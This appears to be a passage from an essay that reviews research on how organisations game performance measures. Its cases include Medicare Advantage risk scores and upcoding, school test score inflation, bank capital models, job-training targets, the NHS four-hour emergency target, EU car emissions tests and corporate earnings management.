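Routine updates to the formula may even make the problem worse. CMS re-estimates the weights from people who remain in traditional Medicare. If the diabetics who cost least to treat leave for private plans, those who remain cost more on average, and the update raises the payment for every diabetic. Brown and colleagues suggested that when unusually large numbers of people with a certain disease leave traditional Medicare, CMS could instead treat this as a sign that it is overpaying for that disease and cut the rate.

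### Whether selection later shrank

The data in that study end in 2006, when the new formula still determined only three-quarters of each score. Research on later years was more favourable to the reform. *New Risk-Adjustment System Was Associated With Reduced Favorable Selection in Medicare Advantage* (McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse, 2012) found that favourable selection fell under the new system. In *How much favorable selection is left in Medicare Advantage?*, Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2015) used a much larger data set covering 2001 to 2010 and concluded that the rules introduced from 2004 had "markedly reduced" the overpayment due to selection. They also thought that some of what remained came from lasting differences between private plans and traditional Medicare rather than new strategies by insurers.

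Both sides could be right about the years they studied. By 2007 to 2009, the government was paying private plans 13 or 14 percent more than traditional Medicare would have spent on an average person. When a plan can profit from almost anyone, it has less reason to search for people who cost less than their score predicts. Brown and colleagues' model predicts this, and membership of private plans grew by 63 percent between 2006 and 2010. If that is the explanation, selection fell because the government overpaid for everybody, rather than because the formula worked.

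The evidence for those years is also mixed. Brown and colleagues note that MedPAC examined all Medicare members in 2007 and 2008 and found about as much selection, for a given score, as their own study had. *Medicare Advantage's favorable selection*, from The Incidental Economist, describes research by Michael Morrisey and others showing that people who moved to private plans cost less in every year from 1999 to 2008 than those who stayed in traditional Medicare, and that people who came back cost much more. But a formula could in principle allow for those differences, so raw costs cannot show whether the payments were wrong.

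*The Comparative Advantage of Medicare Advantage*, by Newhouse, Landrum and colleagues, compared members of two national insurers with people in traditional Medicare in 2012 and 2013. Among people with at least one diagnosis in the formula, each disease was about equally common in both groups. This is good evidence that insurers were no longer avoiding patients with particular diseases, as the reform intended. It is weaker evidence about whether they had attracted the cheapest patients with each disease.

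The one difference between the two groups was that private plan members were more likely to have at least one recorded condition. The researchers thought that private plans were recording diagnoses more thoroughly, which had become profitable.

### Diagnoses become valuable

Before the reform, a private plan earned almost nothing extra if a doctor wrote "diabetes with complications" instead of "diabetes". Once diagnoses determined the payment, the fuller entry could earn the plan much more, and the plan and its doctors supplied it. *Upcoding* means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than would have been recorded for the same person in traditional Medicare.

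Some upcoding is fraud, but much of it may be accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to list every condition, because most of them earn the same either way. CMS sets the weights using their incomplete lists, so even a complete and truthful list from a private plan produces an overpayment. Under the definition used here, such coding is gaming to the extent that it raises the score without better care.

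Researchers cannot measure upcoding just by comparing scores in the two programmes, since the members may differ in health. Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem in *Upcoding* by averaging scores across everyone in a county, whichever programme they had chosen. Suppose the true average is 1, and private plans add 0.1 to each member's score. If the share of people in private plans rises from 20 to 40 percent, the county average rises from 1.02 to 1.04, whether the people who moved were healthy or sick. Moving people between programmes does not change how ill the county is, so the increase reflects the difference in recording.

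They estimated that private plans generated scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that the highest scores came from insurers with the closest ties to doctors, such as doctor-owned insurers. Michael Geruso proposed giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. Such a formula might predict costs less well on paper but lead to more accurate payments.

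CMS has used two remedies. The first cuts every private plan's scores by the same percentage, regardless of how much the plan upcodes. The cut was 5.9 percent in 2026, the legal minimum. MedPAC estimates that in 2024, 16 percent of private plan members were in plans that upcoded by less than the reduction, so it took away more than upcoding had added. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare and still gained substantially despite the reduction.

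The second remedy is a new version of the formula, known as V28, which CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026. CMS designed it to reduce the effect of differences in coding. MedPAC estimates that V28 lowered the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. It puts the gap at about 14 percent in 2024 and expects about 10 percent in 2026, or 4 percent after the flat reduction. This is the clearest success in the formula's history, and it came from making the existing dimensions harder to exploit, twenty years after CMS introduced them.

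### How much the government overpays in 2026

MedPAC expects Medicare to pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, which is $76 billion, or 14 percent, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion to selection and $22 billion to coding, and estimates that without these effects private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. A year earlier, it projected an excess of 20 percent for 2025. It attributes most of the decrease to V28 and to newer data showing slower growth in scores.

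In its $57 billion estimate, MedPAC counts as selection any tendency of private plans to have members who cost less than their scores predict, whatever the reason, so the figure does not measure gaming. Some people, for example, dislike going to the doctor and are happy with a plan that restricts their choice of hospital, and taxpayers overpay for them even if the insurer did not seek them out. The figure is also hard to compare with the fall in selection up to 2010, because the researchers used different methods and private plans now cover a much larger share of Medicare members.

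In July 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, published its own projections, which Becker's reported in *Medicare Advantage enrollment share to reach 57% by 2036*. The CBO projects that federal spending will be 7 percent higher on average for a private plan member than for a member of traditional Medicare, but that moving one person from traditional Medicare to a private plan raises spending on that person by roughly 15 percent. The figures differ because of selection, meaning that people in private plans would have cost less than average in traditional Medicare. If traditional Medicare spends $100 on its average member and the government pays $107 for a private plan member, a 15 percent increase implies that the private plan member would have cost about $93 in traditional Medicare.

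The figure of $1 trillion in overpayments over ten years that has also circulated comes from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026), which applied CBO's 15 percent to all private plan members and held it steady for a decade. CBO did not publish that total.

Insurers and their allies dispute such estimates. Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which CMS leaders estimate the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The memo, *MedPAC*, was written for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans. If the CMS figure is comparable with MedPAC's 4 percent, the cost of upcoding would fall from $22 billion to about $8 to $11 billion. The total would still be more than $60 billion, because most of it comes from selection.

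Another objection, in a statement quoted by Becker's in *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service*, is that MedPAC ignores the value private plans provide. The plans offer benefits traditional Medicare lacks, such as dental care and a cap on out-of-pocket costs. But the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* points out that MedPAC compares spending on private plans with what the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare. The extra benefits may justify some of the difference, but they do not eliminate it. MedPAC also says it lacks data on how much members use them.

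### Audits of diagnoses and fewer quality metrics

CMS can check a private plan's diagnoses against patients' medical records. These audits matter little if a plan repays only the errors found in a small sample. Suppose auditors examine the records of 200 of a plan's 100,000 members and find an average of $500 per member in unsupported payments. If the plan repays only those errors, it owes $100,000. If CMS extrapolates by applying the average to all the members, the plan owes $50 million. Extrapolation makes upcoding much riskier without making the audit more accurate.

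On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed to make extrapolation standard, starting with payments for 2018. The proposal, described in Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026), would also let CMS calculate the amount owed from smaller samples of particular groups of members. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. CMS had announced in 2025 that it would audit every eligible contract each year. It has begun audits for 2018–2021, 2023 and 2024, and expects to release the first findings by the end of 2026.

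Insurers are likely to challenge the rule, as they have before challenged CMS's authority to extrapolate. Their main argument is about fairness between the two programmes. CMS set the weights using traditional Medicare's records, which also contain unsupported diagnoses, and it proposes to make no allowance for this.

Even a fully enforced audit can catch only diagnoses that the medical record doesn't support. It misses accurate diagnoses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would never have recorded, and it does nothing about members who cost less than their true diagnoses predict. MedPAC estimates that these members account for most of the overpayment.

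CMS also tries to measure the quality of care by giving each private plan a star rating based on many metrics, and it pays a bonus for high ratings. Using many metrics is the most familiar way to broaden a measurement, but MedPAC considers this program a failure because, in its view, people can learn little from the ratings about the care they can expect. The bonuses will cost about $16 billion in 2026, and 64 percent of private plan members are in plans that receive one.

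In April 2026, CMS cut almost a dozen of the metrics and returned to an older, more generous bonus system. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul*, reports that plans will receive more than $18 billion extra over ten years. The change could show whether the discarded metrics had been improving care. If plans worked on them only for the rating, care on those metrics should get worse. But CMS changed the bonus at the same time, so it will be difficult to separate the effects.

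### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Surgeons who accepted the sickest patients would have looked worse on raw death rates, so the states adjusted the rates for age and illness. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003).

Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so the death rate among their patients could fall even if no surgeon improved. The researchers therefore also followed elderly people who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery, because a report card can hardly affect who has a heart attack. They compared these patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients in other states, before and after publication began.

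After publication, patients entering bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Surgeons performed more operations, and the additional patients were less ill. One benefit was that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

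A surgeon who examines a patient can see signs of danger that the adjustment formula doesn't include. Even with an excellent formula, luck still strongly affects a surgeon's results, since one extra death among 100 operations raises the death rate by a percentage point. A surgeon worried about his reputation may therefore turn away a high-risk patient even when the formula estimates the risk correctly, because the outcome is less predictable. More precise measurement would have helped here, for example by averaging results over several years.

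The study compares adjusted report cards with no report cards, so it cannot show whether surgeons would have avoided more patients if the states had published raw death rates, although they probably would have.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks must finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as *capital*, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe the company was. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, which paid more interest but required no more capital. Basel II let banks calculate the requirement with their own models of each borrower's risk if the regulator approved.

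German banks began using these models in 2007 and switched one group of loans at a time, which let Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compare loans under the new models with loans still under the old approach. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. An earlier version estimated that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models predicted.

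The interest rates on the loans were an untargeted measure of risk, because they did not affect how much capital the regulator required. Loans made under the new models carried higher interest rates, even though the models rated them as safer. The banks seem to have understood the risk well enough when they set the rates.

As in Medicare, the organisation with money at stake supplied the new information. Under the first Basel agreement, a bank could choose to lend to riskier companies but had little room to dispute how much capital each loan required. Basel II removed a crude incentive to take risks but gave banks a reason to underestimate them. Regulators had to approve the banks' models, which provided some verification, but it can take years of default data to show that a model is biased, and by then the bank has already lent the money.

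### One more pollutant for Chinese officials

Chinese officials near a provincial border had little reason to clean up a river when the pollution flowed to the next province. In the mid-2000s, the central government added a dimension to the goal itself when it began to judge them on *chemical oxygen demand*, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollution in water. This mainly measures organic waste. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (2015), by Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao, examines readings from monitoring stations before and after the change.

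The targeted pollution fell at provincial borders. Officials could still influence manual readings in those years, so some of the improvement may have been false. But He and colleagues found that factories just upstream of a monitoring station discharged less, so probably not all of the improvement was false. Here the officials had to get factories to change what they released, whereas an insurer could raise a risk score by filling in a form more thoroughly.

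Heavy metals, which were not part of the target and did not count towards officials' promotions, did not fall. They can be dangerous even in small quantities, and treating a factory's organic waste does not necessarily remove them. In Andhra Pradesh, bonuses for mathematics and language had also been followed by better results in science, but the river target brought no similar benefit for metals. Kahn, Li and Zhao did not find that the metals had increased either. Officials appear to have added work on the targeted pollutant without changing what they did about metals, so people downstream were better off than before but still exposed to them.

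## Checking targets against measures nobody is paid on

If a targeted measure improves and an untargeted measure of the same goal does not, the gain probably comes from gaming. Researchers could use heavy metals in Chinese rivers and deaths among Medicare enrollees as untargeted measures because no official or insurer was paid to change them. Studies of schools, job training, hospitals and cars rely on the same kind of comparison.

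A second test that covers different material can make honest teaching look like gaming, but if it resembles the first test too closely, gains from coaching will look like learning. The second test can also be too noisy to show whether a modest gain was real.

### State tests and the national test

Daniel Koretz, an American specialist in educational testing, did much of the early work on *score inflation*, meaning gains on a test that exceed the gains in what the test is supposed to measure. His first study, published in 1991 with Robert Linn and others, looked at a large, unnamed school district that had used one commercial test for years and then switched to a similar one. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes, the pupils scored about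 half a year lower than earlier pupils had when that test still counted. Schools had apparently learned to prepare for whichever test was in use.

A larger case comes from Kentucky, which in 1992 introduced a test that brought schools rewards or sanctions. The untargeted measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each state. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that scores on the two tests should have moved more or less together. But between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in his own analysis, and slipped slightly on NAEP. He concluded that "the gains in the state test were bogus". According to the Hoover Institution, Kentucky's results on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s. The ACT is a weaker check because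 the pupils who take it are older and many of them hope to go to college.

Phelps disputes this reading in *Source of Lake Wobegon*. He calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and objects that the 1991 study named neither the district nor the tests. He also complains that researchers blamed coaching and dismissed deliberate cheating by educators. Coaching and cheating are both gaming as defined here, but outside invigilators would stop only the cheating.

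*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) provides much broader evidence on the size of the gap. It compares 628 pairs of two-year changes in state test and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, matched by state, subject and grade, and excludes the pandemic years and any period in which a state changed its test. State scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies had found a gap of about 0.08, one in 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and the other in four states in the 1990s. Kentucky was therefore an extreme case, but a gap of 0.05 every two years would add up to 0.25 over ten years if a state kept the same test and the rate held.

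Their estimates also suggest that if one state's scores rose by 0.1 standard deviations more than another's on the states' own tests, the expected difference on NAEP was only about 0.02. Gaming may not explain all of the other 0.08. For example, state language tests sometimes include writing, and states can make small errors when they try to keep a test equally hard from year to year. reardon and colleagues describe the average gap but do not claim to know its cause.

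NAEP is itself imprecise. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, and the usual error in a two-year change is about 0.045 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap. NAEP could expose Kentucky's gain, and it can reveal a small gap across hundreds of comparisons. But it cannot show whether a typical state inflated its scores over a particular two years, so it is unlikely to expose a dubious gain of 0.05.

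### Where Chicago's extra points came from

In 1996 and 1997, Chicago began making pupils repeat a year if they did badly on a standardized test, and putting low-scoring schools on probation. Brian Jacob found in a 2005 study that math and reading scores on that test then rose sharply relative to both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils showed no corresponding gain on a low-stakes state exam. Answers to individual questions suggested that pupils had learned skills specific to the high-stakes test and were trying harder on it.

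Jacob also looked at what the test did not measure and found that teachers placed more children in special education, held some back before they reached the grades in which the test counted, and shifted effort away from science and social studies. All of these responses are consistent with the linear model's prediction about unmeasured tasks.

Some teachers cheated. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave the same unlikely strings of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and more often when the incentives were stronger. The city later let them choose classes for a retest under outside supervision. Scores fell steeply in the classes they suspected of cheating and hardly at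 all in those they had picked as examples of good teaching.

The retest isolated the effect of cheating unusually well, because the same pupils took a similar test within weeks and only the opportunity to cheat had been removed. But cheating of this kind cannot explain most of Chicago's improvement. If it added a full school year to the scores of one class in twenty, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. The method would miss more careful cheats, though it seems unlikely that there were enough of them to explain the rest of the improvement.

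Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied a problem that even perfect exam supervision would not fix. Under the federal No Child Left Behind Act, a school's rating depended on the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. If the pass mark was 60, raising a very weak pupil's score from 20 to 35 did nothing for the school's rating. Neal and Schanzenbach compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the state test after the law arrived with earlier fifth-graders who had had similar scores in third grade. Pupils in the middle of the range, who had a realistic chance of passing, did better than their predecessors, but the weakest pupils did not. The pass rate hides this diversion of effort, but it can be seen in individual pupils' scores on the same test.

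### Texas pupils at age twenty-five

Koretz described a divergence like Kentucky's during the "Texas miracle" of the 1990s, when scores on the state's test rose sharply. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed Texas pupils into adult life and found that some had nonetheless gained a good deal.

Earnings are an excellent untargeted measure in one respect, because teachers cannot coach pupils to earn more eight years later. Texas rated its high schools partly by their exam pass rates and raised the required rates over time, so the same school could be safe in one year and at risk in another. Pupils in schools that risked being rated "Low Performing" scored higher on the exams that counted towards the rating, were more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and earned more at 25.

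Schools under pressure to win a higher rating had no such success overall, and their lowest-scoring pupils suffered large losses in education and earnings. These schools appear to have classified more weak pupils as needing special education, which kept their results out of the rating. One likely reason for the difference is that a school near the bottom had too many weak pupils to exempt and had to teach them, whereas a school seeking a better rating might need to exempt only a few.

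The same state test therefore encouraged some schools to teach and others to select which pupils counted. Comparing average state scores with average NAEP scores could not distinguish these responses, and neither could a better test. Texas could have reduced the harm by limiting exemptions, so that the scores covered the pupils most likely to be left out. Checking against earnings takes years. By the time these pupils were 25, their schools had long since responded to several more rounds of ratings.

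### Testing whether a reward spoils a measure

Officials often choose a target because it has tracked the goal well in the past. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, endorses Koretz and Laura Hamilton's argument that evidence gathered when little depends on a test isn't enough to justify using the test for accountability. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke turned the same concern into a statistical test, which compares how closely a measure follows the true goal before and after someone attaches a reward to it.

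Suppose the amount that job-training centres really help people has a variance of 4 across centres. Each centre's measured result equals this contribution plus luck, which has a variance of 1. After the government starts to pay for results, gaming also adds to each centre's measured result, by an amount with a variance of 4 across centres. The table shows two possibilities, assuming real contributions vary as much as before.

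| | Variance of the measure | Covariance with the goal | Correlation with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 5 | 4 | 0.89 |
| After, if gaming is unrelated to good training | 9 | 4 | 0.67 |
| After, if the centres that game most train least | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |

The correlation falls in both cases, but the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together without adjusting for their spread, falls only in the second. Sloof and van Praag (2014) explain how Courty and Marschke use this difference in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*. A lower correlation shows that the measure is distorted, but this may only mean that people are doing useful work in the wrong proportions. If overall incentives have not weakened, a lower covariance is evidence of unproductive gaming.

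The test relies on differences between agencies, so it can't detect inflation that is the same at all of them. If every agency inflated its results by 10 points, the correlation would not change. Comparing the average gain on the target with the average gain on an untargeted measure would catch this, so the two methods work best together.

The test also needs a good measure of the true goal. A job-training programme is meant to raise people's earnings, but nobody can observe what they would have earned without it. To estimate the difference, the American government ran a randomised evaluation in 16 of its more than 620 training centres. It took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. Using such scarce data, Courty and Marschke found evidence of distortion, but Sloof and van Praag describe the support as weak.

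Sloof and van Praag then applied the test to firms that began basing executives' bonuses on Economic Value Added, a version of profit that subtracts a charge for the capital a firm uses. They compared these firms with similar ones that had not adopted the measure, because firms may adopt a measure just after it has happened to track their share returns unusually well, and the association would then weaken even without gaming. They concluded that executives could game the measure, but noted that it might still be less distorted than the alternatives.

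### Twenty years of revising the job-training measures

The job-training programme is also one of the best-documented cases of officials trying to repair a target. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces the programme's measures from the early 1980s to the early 2000s. The Department of Labor gave local centres wide discretion over whom to train and how. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, centres that met their targets received modestly larger budgets.

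The main early target was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Under the previous law, centres could choose that day freely, and some kept cases open for two or three years after the last contact. In response, the department required centres to close a case after 90 days without any training.

This rule limited the delay to 90 days. If a trainee had a job when her training ended, the centre closed her case at once. If not, it waited and closed the case as soon as she found work, or on the last permitted day if she did not. Courty and Marschke estimate that the employment rate would have been 20 percent lower if centres had had to report it on the day training ended.

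The centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year makes it hard to believe that they were using the extra weeks to help people find work. Centres just above their target held the cases of their remaining unemployed trainees over until the next year, while centres well above it, or too far below to reach it, closed those cases because doing so could no longer change that year's result.

The centres that did this most also produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the dates took resources away from training. But badly run centres may have both trained people poorly and relied more on such tricks, so the comparison cannot prove how much harm the tricks did.

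In 1990, the department replaced these measures with employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. It also dropped a target for the cost of each job placement, because the target had discouraged longer training. Organisations that sold expensive classroom courses had lobbied against the cost target, which may have influenced the decision.

Courty and Marschke then asked managers how their centres had responded. Nine of the eleven who answered said staff had begun to monitor people during the three months. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and arranged counselling for anyone who had lost a job. Others paid for childcare or transport, or urged employers to be patient. The calls and the help stopped after week 13.

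Some of this support was probably useful, since a person who keeps a job for three months because the centre paid her bus fare may keep it for longer. But support that ends on the measurement date looks designed for the measurement, and the reform may have done little more than shift the centres' attention to a date three months later. The answers are managers' recollections from a small number of places, so they cannot show which effect was larger.

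The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 extended the follow-up period to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also compared earnings before and after training, to give centres less reason to choose people who would have found good jobs anyway. But people's earnings usually dip just before they enrol and would partly recover without help, so a centre could look effective by enrolling people at their lowest point. A 2014 law extended the follow-up to about a year by measuring employment in the second and fourth quarters after people left.

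Officials had also tried to influence selection by changing how much credit centres earned for serving different groups. *Curbing Creamskimming*, by Courty, Kim and Marschke, found that caseworkers enrolled more people from groups that had become more rewarding, but that the additional people were weaker performers within those groups. The paper concludes that the incentives reduced selection between groups but left room for it within them. Selection within groups resembles Medicare's problem with patients who have expensive diagnoses but cost little to treat, though here the policy brought in people who might otherwise have received no training.

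Courty and Marschke are fairly optimistic about this history. The department noticed how centres exploited each rule and prevented some of it, and they argue that officials can only discover such responses by trying a measure out. But almost a decade passed between the main revisions, and the follow-up measures still used a date that centres could prepare for. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long window, which would reward centres for keeping people in work throughout.

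### Four hours in an English emergency department

In the early 2000s, the National Health Service in England set hospitals a target of admitting, transferring or discharging almost every emergency patient within four hours of arrival. The target was 98 percent of patients from 2004 and 95 percent from 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of gaming in 2006. When the government measured performance over a single week in 2003, hospitals brought in extra staff and postponed operations that week. Some patients waited in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they came in. Other researchers found that many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline.

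In a 2009 study, Steven Kelman and John Friedman tested critics' predictions that hospitals would rush patients through or neglect other work to meet the target. Waiting times improved dramatically, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any of the predicted side effects. The stories about ambulances and extra staff could still be true, because such incidents can happen without being common or harmful enough to affect a hospital's overall results. But the study weakens the claim that the shorter waits came at the expense of care.

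Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the rush before the deadline to estimate how the target affected individual patients. They compared actual waiting times with an estimate of how waits would have been distributed without the target, much as researchers had done with Regents scores near the pass mark. The target shortened waits by about 20 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also ordered more tests and treatment in the emergency department, and admitted more people to hospital wards, which was expensive.

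Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 percent. Hospitals earned nothing under this target for reducing deaths, and a death is difficult to misreport. The researchers found that the improvement more likely came from the shorter waits than from the extra admissions, and judged the policy worth its cost.

A cluster of results next to a threshold can thus reflect very different behavior. In New York, teachers had changed marks, while in England, staff moved real patients faster, including some whom they admitted mainly to meet the deadline. The estimate depends on an assumption about what waiting times would have been without the target, and it applies to patients whom hospitals could still treat before the deadline. Once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target no longer rewards speed. This matters more now because English hospitals last met the 95 percent standard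 in 2015.

### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. It relies on laboratory tests, so the fuel people use on the road is a natural untargeted measure. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has long compared laboratory results with fuel use on the road, which it takes from drivers' fuel logs and company records. Drivers who keep logs may not be typical, but a change in the gap between the two is informative as long as the same sort of people keep logging.

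Under the old test, the gap grew from about 8 percent in 2001 to about 39 percent in 2017. The test let manufacturers use unusually light cars and favourable settings, and some taped over the seams around the doors to reduce drag. Reynaert and Sallee's study of the period documented "startling increases in gaming". In their simulations, car buyers as a group were still better off, because cheaper compliance lowered car prices by more than the misleading fuel figures cost them. That gain to buyers does not recover the emission cuts that never happened.

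In 2017, Europe began phasing in a more demanding procedure, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It uses a longer and faster driving cycle, accounts more fully for a car's optional equipment, and gives manufacturers less freedom in how they prepare the car. These changes improved both the breadth of the test and its verification.

| New cars | Source of road figures | Road emissions compared with official figure |
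|---|---|---|
| 2001, old test | Drivers' logs and company records | About 8% higher |
| 2017, old test | Drivers' logs and company records | About 39% higher |
| 2018, WLTP | German drivers' logs | About 8% higher |
| 2022, WLTP | German drivers' logs | About 14% higher |
| 2021, WLTP, petrol | Meters in the cars | About 24% higher |
| 2021, WLTP, diesel | Meters in the cars | About 18% higher |
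| 2021, WLTP, plug-in hybrid | Meters in the cars | About 3.5 times as high |

The new test closed most of the gap, but the gap then began to widen again. The ICCT's figures for 2018 and 2022 come from the same German source, so a change of method probably doesn't explain why the gap nearly doubled between those years. The meter figures the European Commission published in 2024 are higher, but they cover different cars and drivers, so they are not evidence of a further increase. For petrol and diesel cars, even the meter figures are well below the 2017 gap of 39 percent.

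The very low gap in 2018 may be partly due to gaming. The EU planned to set later limits as percentage cuts from a starting point based on WLTP results, so manufacturers stood to gain from high readings in the first years. The Commission reported in 2018 that some test results looked inflated and changed the rules for calculating the starting point. Campbell's rumours about depressed first test scores describe the same trick. Once the starting point was fixed, manufacturers again wanted low readings, so one would expect the gap to grow. Its growth doesn't prove gaming, since traffic and driving habits also changed during the pandemic.

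Plug-in hybrids exceed their official emissions figures by the most, for a different reason. The official figure is a weighted average of a test on battery power and a test on petrol or diesel, and the weights depend on an assumed share of distance driven on electricity. Drivers charged their cars far less than that share required. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, calculated from the official meter data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted almost five times their official figure. More careful laboratory tests of the two modes could not have prevented this, because the error was in the weights. In 2025 the EU began to use a lower assumed share of electric driving for new models.

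The meters now built into new cars record fuel use over a car's life, and European law requires the Commission to consider using their readings to adjust manufacturers' figures from 2030. That would bring the target much closer to the goal, but it would also give manufacturers a reason to influence the meters. Researchers would again need drivers' fuel logs to check the readings.

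## Corporate short-termism: archives, surveys and a laboratory experiment

Nobody can check a company's long-run value the way they can check a fuel figure against drivers' logs. Shareholders want the cash a business will produce over many years, but most of that lies in the future, so they rely heavily on *earnings*, the profit a company reports. Listed American companies publish their earnings every quarter. Financial analysts forecast the next quarter's earnings per share, and the average of their forecasts, known as the consensus, serves as a target. If a company falls a cent or two short, its share price can drop sharply.

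Lawmakers and regulators have tried to improve this measure by making the accounts harder to falsify and by requiring companies to report more often. Researchers have studied both changes using company records, surveys and an experiment, but disagree about whether managers now do less harm to their companies for the sake of a quarterly number.

### Two ways to raise this quarter's profit

Earnings differ from the cash a company takes in. If a manufacturer delivers $10 million of machines in March and the customers pay in May, the sale counts towards first-quarter earnings even though no money has arrived. Accountants call the adjustments that account for this difference *accruals*, and many of them depend on judgement. For instance, the manufacturer has to estimate how much its customers will never pay. If an honest estimate is $500,000 and the managers enter $300,000, first-quarter profit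 is $200,000 higher, with no change in sales or cash.

This is *accrual management*. It is close to falsification as defined here, although much of it is legal because accounting rules allow different estimates. The gain in profit also tends to reverse, because when the unpaid bills arrive, a later quarter's profit falls by the same $200,000.

*Real earnings management* changes the business instead of the estimates. Spending on research, advertising and maintenance generally counts against profit immediately, so postponing a $200,000 repair raises this quarter's profit by $200,000. A factory can also raise profit by making goods it cannot sell. Suppose it has fixed costs of $1 million a quarter and sells 100,000 units. If it makes exactly 100,000, each unit is assigned $10 of fixed cost, and the full $1 million counts against profit. If it makes 125,000, each is assigned $8, so only $800,000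 counts against profit this quarter. The other $200,000 is included in the recorded value of the 25,000 unsold units. Profit is higher even though the company has spent more on materials.

An auditor can ask why managers expect so few unpaid bills, but would find it much harder to object to a late repair or a cancelled research project, because those decisions are the managers' job. Displacement is also more likely here than in the linear model of the school, where stopping one kind of gaming did not by itself increase another. A manager who is two cents short of the target and can't make up the difference by changing the estimates has more reason to cut the research budget.

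### What finance executives said they would do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. They asked what a company might do, within the accounting rules, if it seemed likely, near the end of a quarter, to miss its earnings target.

| Possible action | Type | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|---|
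| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like | Real | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | Real | 55.3% |
| Book revenue this quarter, if either quarter is justified | Accounting | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | Real | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accounting | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounting | 21.3% |
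| Alter accounting assumptions | Accounting | 7.9% |

Cutting spending isn't always harmful, since a company with disappointing sales may have good reason to advertise less. The answers about delaying a project are stronger evidence of harm, because the wording of the question included a loss of value.

Another question described a project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost 12 percent, but would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share. When the company was on course for $2.00 and would still meet the forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. When it was on course for $1.90 and would miss the forecast, the chance fell to 59 percent. The same executives judged the same project in both cases, so a general dislike of such projects cannot explain the difference.

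The chance of taking the project did not recover when the company was going to miss the target anyway. It was 55 percent for a company heading for $1.80 and 52 percent for one heading for $1.40. If only the target mattered, a company already 50 cents short would have had little reason to turn the project down, and the result surprised Graham and colleagues. Executives apparently dislike lowering poor earnings further. A researcher who looked for gaming only among companies that narrowly hit the consensus would miss this behavior.

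In the interviews, executives said investors expect a sound company to be able to find the extra cent or two per share needed to meet an earnings target. If it misses, investors suspect deeper trouble. One executive compared a missed target to seeing a single cockroach and assuming there are more. In the survey, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. Many thought this was the lesser evil, and they may be right for a single company whose investors react this way.

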